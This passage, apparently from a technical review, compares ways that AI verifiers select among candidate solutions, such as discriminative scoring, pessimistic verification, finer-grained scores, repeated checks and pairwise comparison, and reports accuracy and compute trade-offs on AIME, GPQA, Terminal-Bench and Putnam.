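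The finding is thus mainly evidence about how Gemini's scores behave at the top of the range. The study's results on an earlier AIME exam also support this. At a moderate threshold, the verifier accepted 93% of correct solutions and 7% of wrong ones. With those rates, a problem on which one solution in 200 is correct would have a ceiling of only 6%. The verifier could find the correct answer, 601, because the one solution that reached it scored far above the wrong ones.

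The evidence for implicit scaling also rests on few problems. Zhao and colleagues left out every problem that the majority vote answered correctly, along with those where a sample of 50 solutions would probably be all correct or all incorrect. Based on their totals, at most 7 AIME problems and 35 MATH problems remained. They averaged over 20 repetitions, but every repetition drew from the same 200 solutions.

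In their pairwise comparisons, by contrast, the verdict on one solution does depend on the others. Where two solutions disagree, at least one must be wrong, so the verifier can look for errors there. Checking solved 467 MATH problems with these comparisons and 457 without them, while the majority vote solved 460.

### Cheap scores combined with votes

A discriminative verifier uses much less compute per check than a generative one. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* describes a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminative verifier that scored solutions by a 32B DeepSeek model. Scoring 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem took 2% of the compute needed to write them, so λ was about 0.02. For a single check by the 32B generative verifier from *Heimdall* (2025), λ was about 1.55.

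As described earlier, its scores worked best in combination with votes. One rule adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer and submits the answer with the highest total. Another, called pessimistic verification, submits the answer with the highest value of

average score − 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1),

where n is the number of solutions that gave that answer. With 32 solutions, a lone answer with a score of 0.95 drops to 0.08, while an answer that 15 solutions share, with an average score of 0.6, drops only to 0.49.

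With 32 solutions, this rule reached 69.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 66.6% for majority vote and 60.8% for choosing the highest-scoring solution. On GPQA, whose science questions were unlike the verifier's training problems, it reached 65.6%, compared with 63.5% for majority vote.

The generative verifier from *Heimdall* also used pessimistic verification, so comparing it with the low-compute scores mostly tested how to divide compute between solutions and checks. The low-compute scores gave higher accuracy on AIME 2025 at budgets below 2.2 × 10^16 operations. That budget is enough for about 34 solutions with low-compute scores, or about 9 solutions with two generative checks each. The generative verifier did better at higher budgets because additional solutions brought diminishing returns.

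On a single GPU, the generative method overtook the faster scoring method at 22.5 minutes per problem. The faster method's largest lead, 15.3 percentage points, came at 13.8 minutes. Based on the measured times, the generative method could handle only one or two solutions in that time, while the faster method could choose among about 16. Most of the lead therefore comes from having more solutions rather than from judging them better.

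The study compares results at a range of budgets, with one generator and two verifiers, but does not fit a scaling law to them. The results also suggest that Singhi and colleagues' crossovers partly depend on the selection rule, since their method selected solutions by verifier score alone and ignored agreement between solutions.

### Getting more from each check

Developers can also change what happens within a check. Kwok and colleagues tested three ways of doing this, with Gemini 2.5 Flash judging AI agents' attempts at Terminal-Bench V2 tasks:

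- **Finer scores.** A model that writes a score has a probability for every possible score. Instead of taking the likeliest one, the verifier averages over them all. Suppose the model gives one attempt a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and gives another attempt 80% and 20%. The likeliest score is 5 for both, but the averages are 4.6 and 4.8.
- **Repetition.** The verifier judges the same attempts several times and averages the results.
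- **Separate criteria.** The verifier judges whether an attempt meets the task's requirements, whether its output has the right form and whether its logs show errors, then averages the three scores.

The table shows how often the verifier scored a successful attempt above a failed attempt at the same task. Random scores would achieve 50%.

| Change | Before | After | Compute per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
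| 20 score levels instead of 1 | 73.1% | 77.5% | Almost unchanged |
| 16 evaluations instead of 1 | 74.7% | 77.5% | 16 times |
| 3 criteria instead of 1 | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% | 3 times |

Finer scores bring the largest gain and take almost no extra compute. Repeating checks takes a lot of compute and helps less with each repetition. Kwok and colleagues attribute these diminishing returns to correlated errors on harder cases. The three gains would not simply add up, since the first two series appear to end at the same setting. Kwok and colleagues call the three changes scaling axes, but they fit no formula to them, and the measurements come from 200 attempts on one benchmark.

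Finer scores help partly by breaking ties. In one task, a verifier with a five-point scale judged the same pair of attempts 100 times, preferring the correct one 12 times and tying 88 times. Breaking those ties at random would make it right 56% of the time. Averaging over the five scores raised this to 69%, and using 20 levels raised it to 77%.

Comparing solutions in pairs is another way to break ties. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on programming problems with a fixed number of model calls. With 64 calls, Qwen3-4B could write 32 programs and score each one separately, or write 16 and make 48 comparisons. Separate scoring solved about 33% of the problems, while comparison solved about 45% from half as many programs. In one example, the model gave 12 of 16 programs the maximum score when it judged them separately.

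Comparing every pair takes a lot of compute as the pool grows, since 20 candidates form 190 pairs. Kwok and colleagues first compare each candidate with two others, then compare all of them with the few that did best. With 20 candidates and three leaders, both steps together take 74 comparisons.

With all three changes, their verifier raised GPT-5.5's success rate on Terminal-Bench V2 from 83.1% to 86.5% by choosing among five attempts. Coverage for those five attempts was 92.1%, so perfect selection could have added another 5.6 points, compared with the roughly 12 suggested by the leaderboard's pooled coverage. Each comparison used three criteria, each repeated eight times. Kwok and colleagues did not test whether using the same compute for further attempts would have helped more.

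Making a check longer may help more than repeating it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested how well models find faulty steps in solutions to difficult mathematics problems. Letting gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, reason for longer raised its score from 60 to 71 out of 100. Combining up to 16 short checks brought no substantial gain.

Repeating checks can still be useful when a system needs to be strict. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used repeated checks on mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to vote on. Their model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and checked each one 64 times, then revised the best proofs in up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. If checks erred independently, a flawed proof with a 90% chance of passing each check would pass all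 64 only about once in 850 attempts. But a correct proof with a 99% chance of passing each check would fail at least one almost half the time, so a rule this strict needs a verifier that rarely rejects correct proofs.
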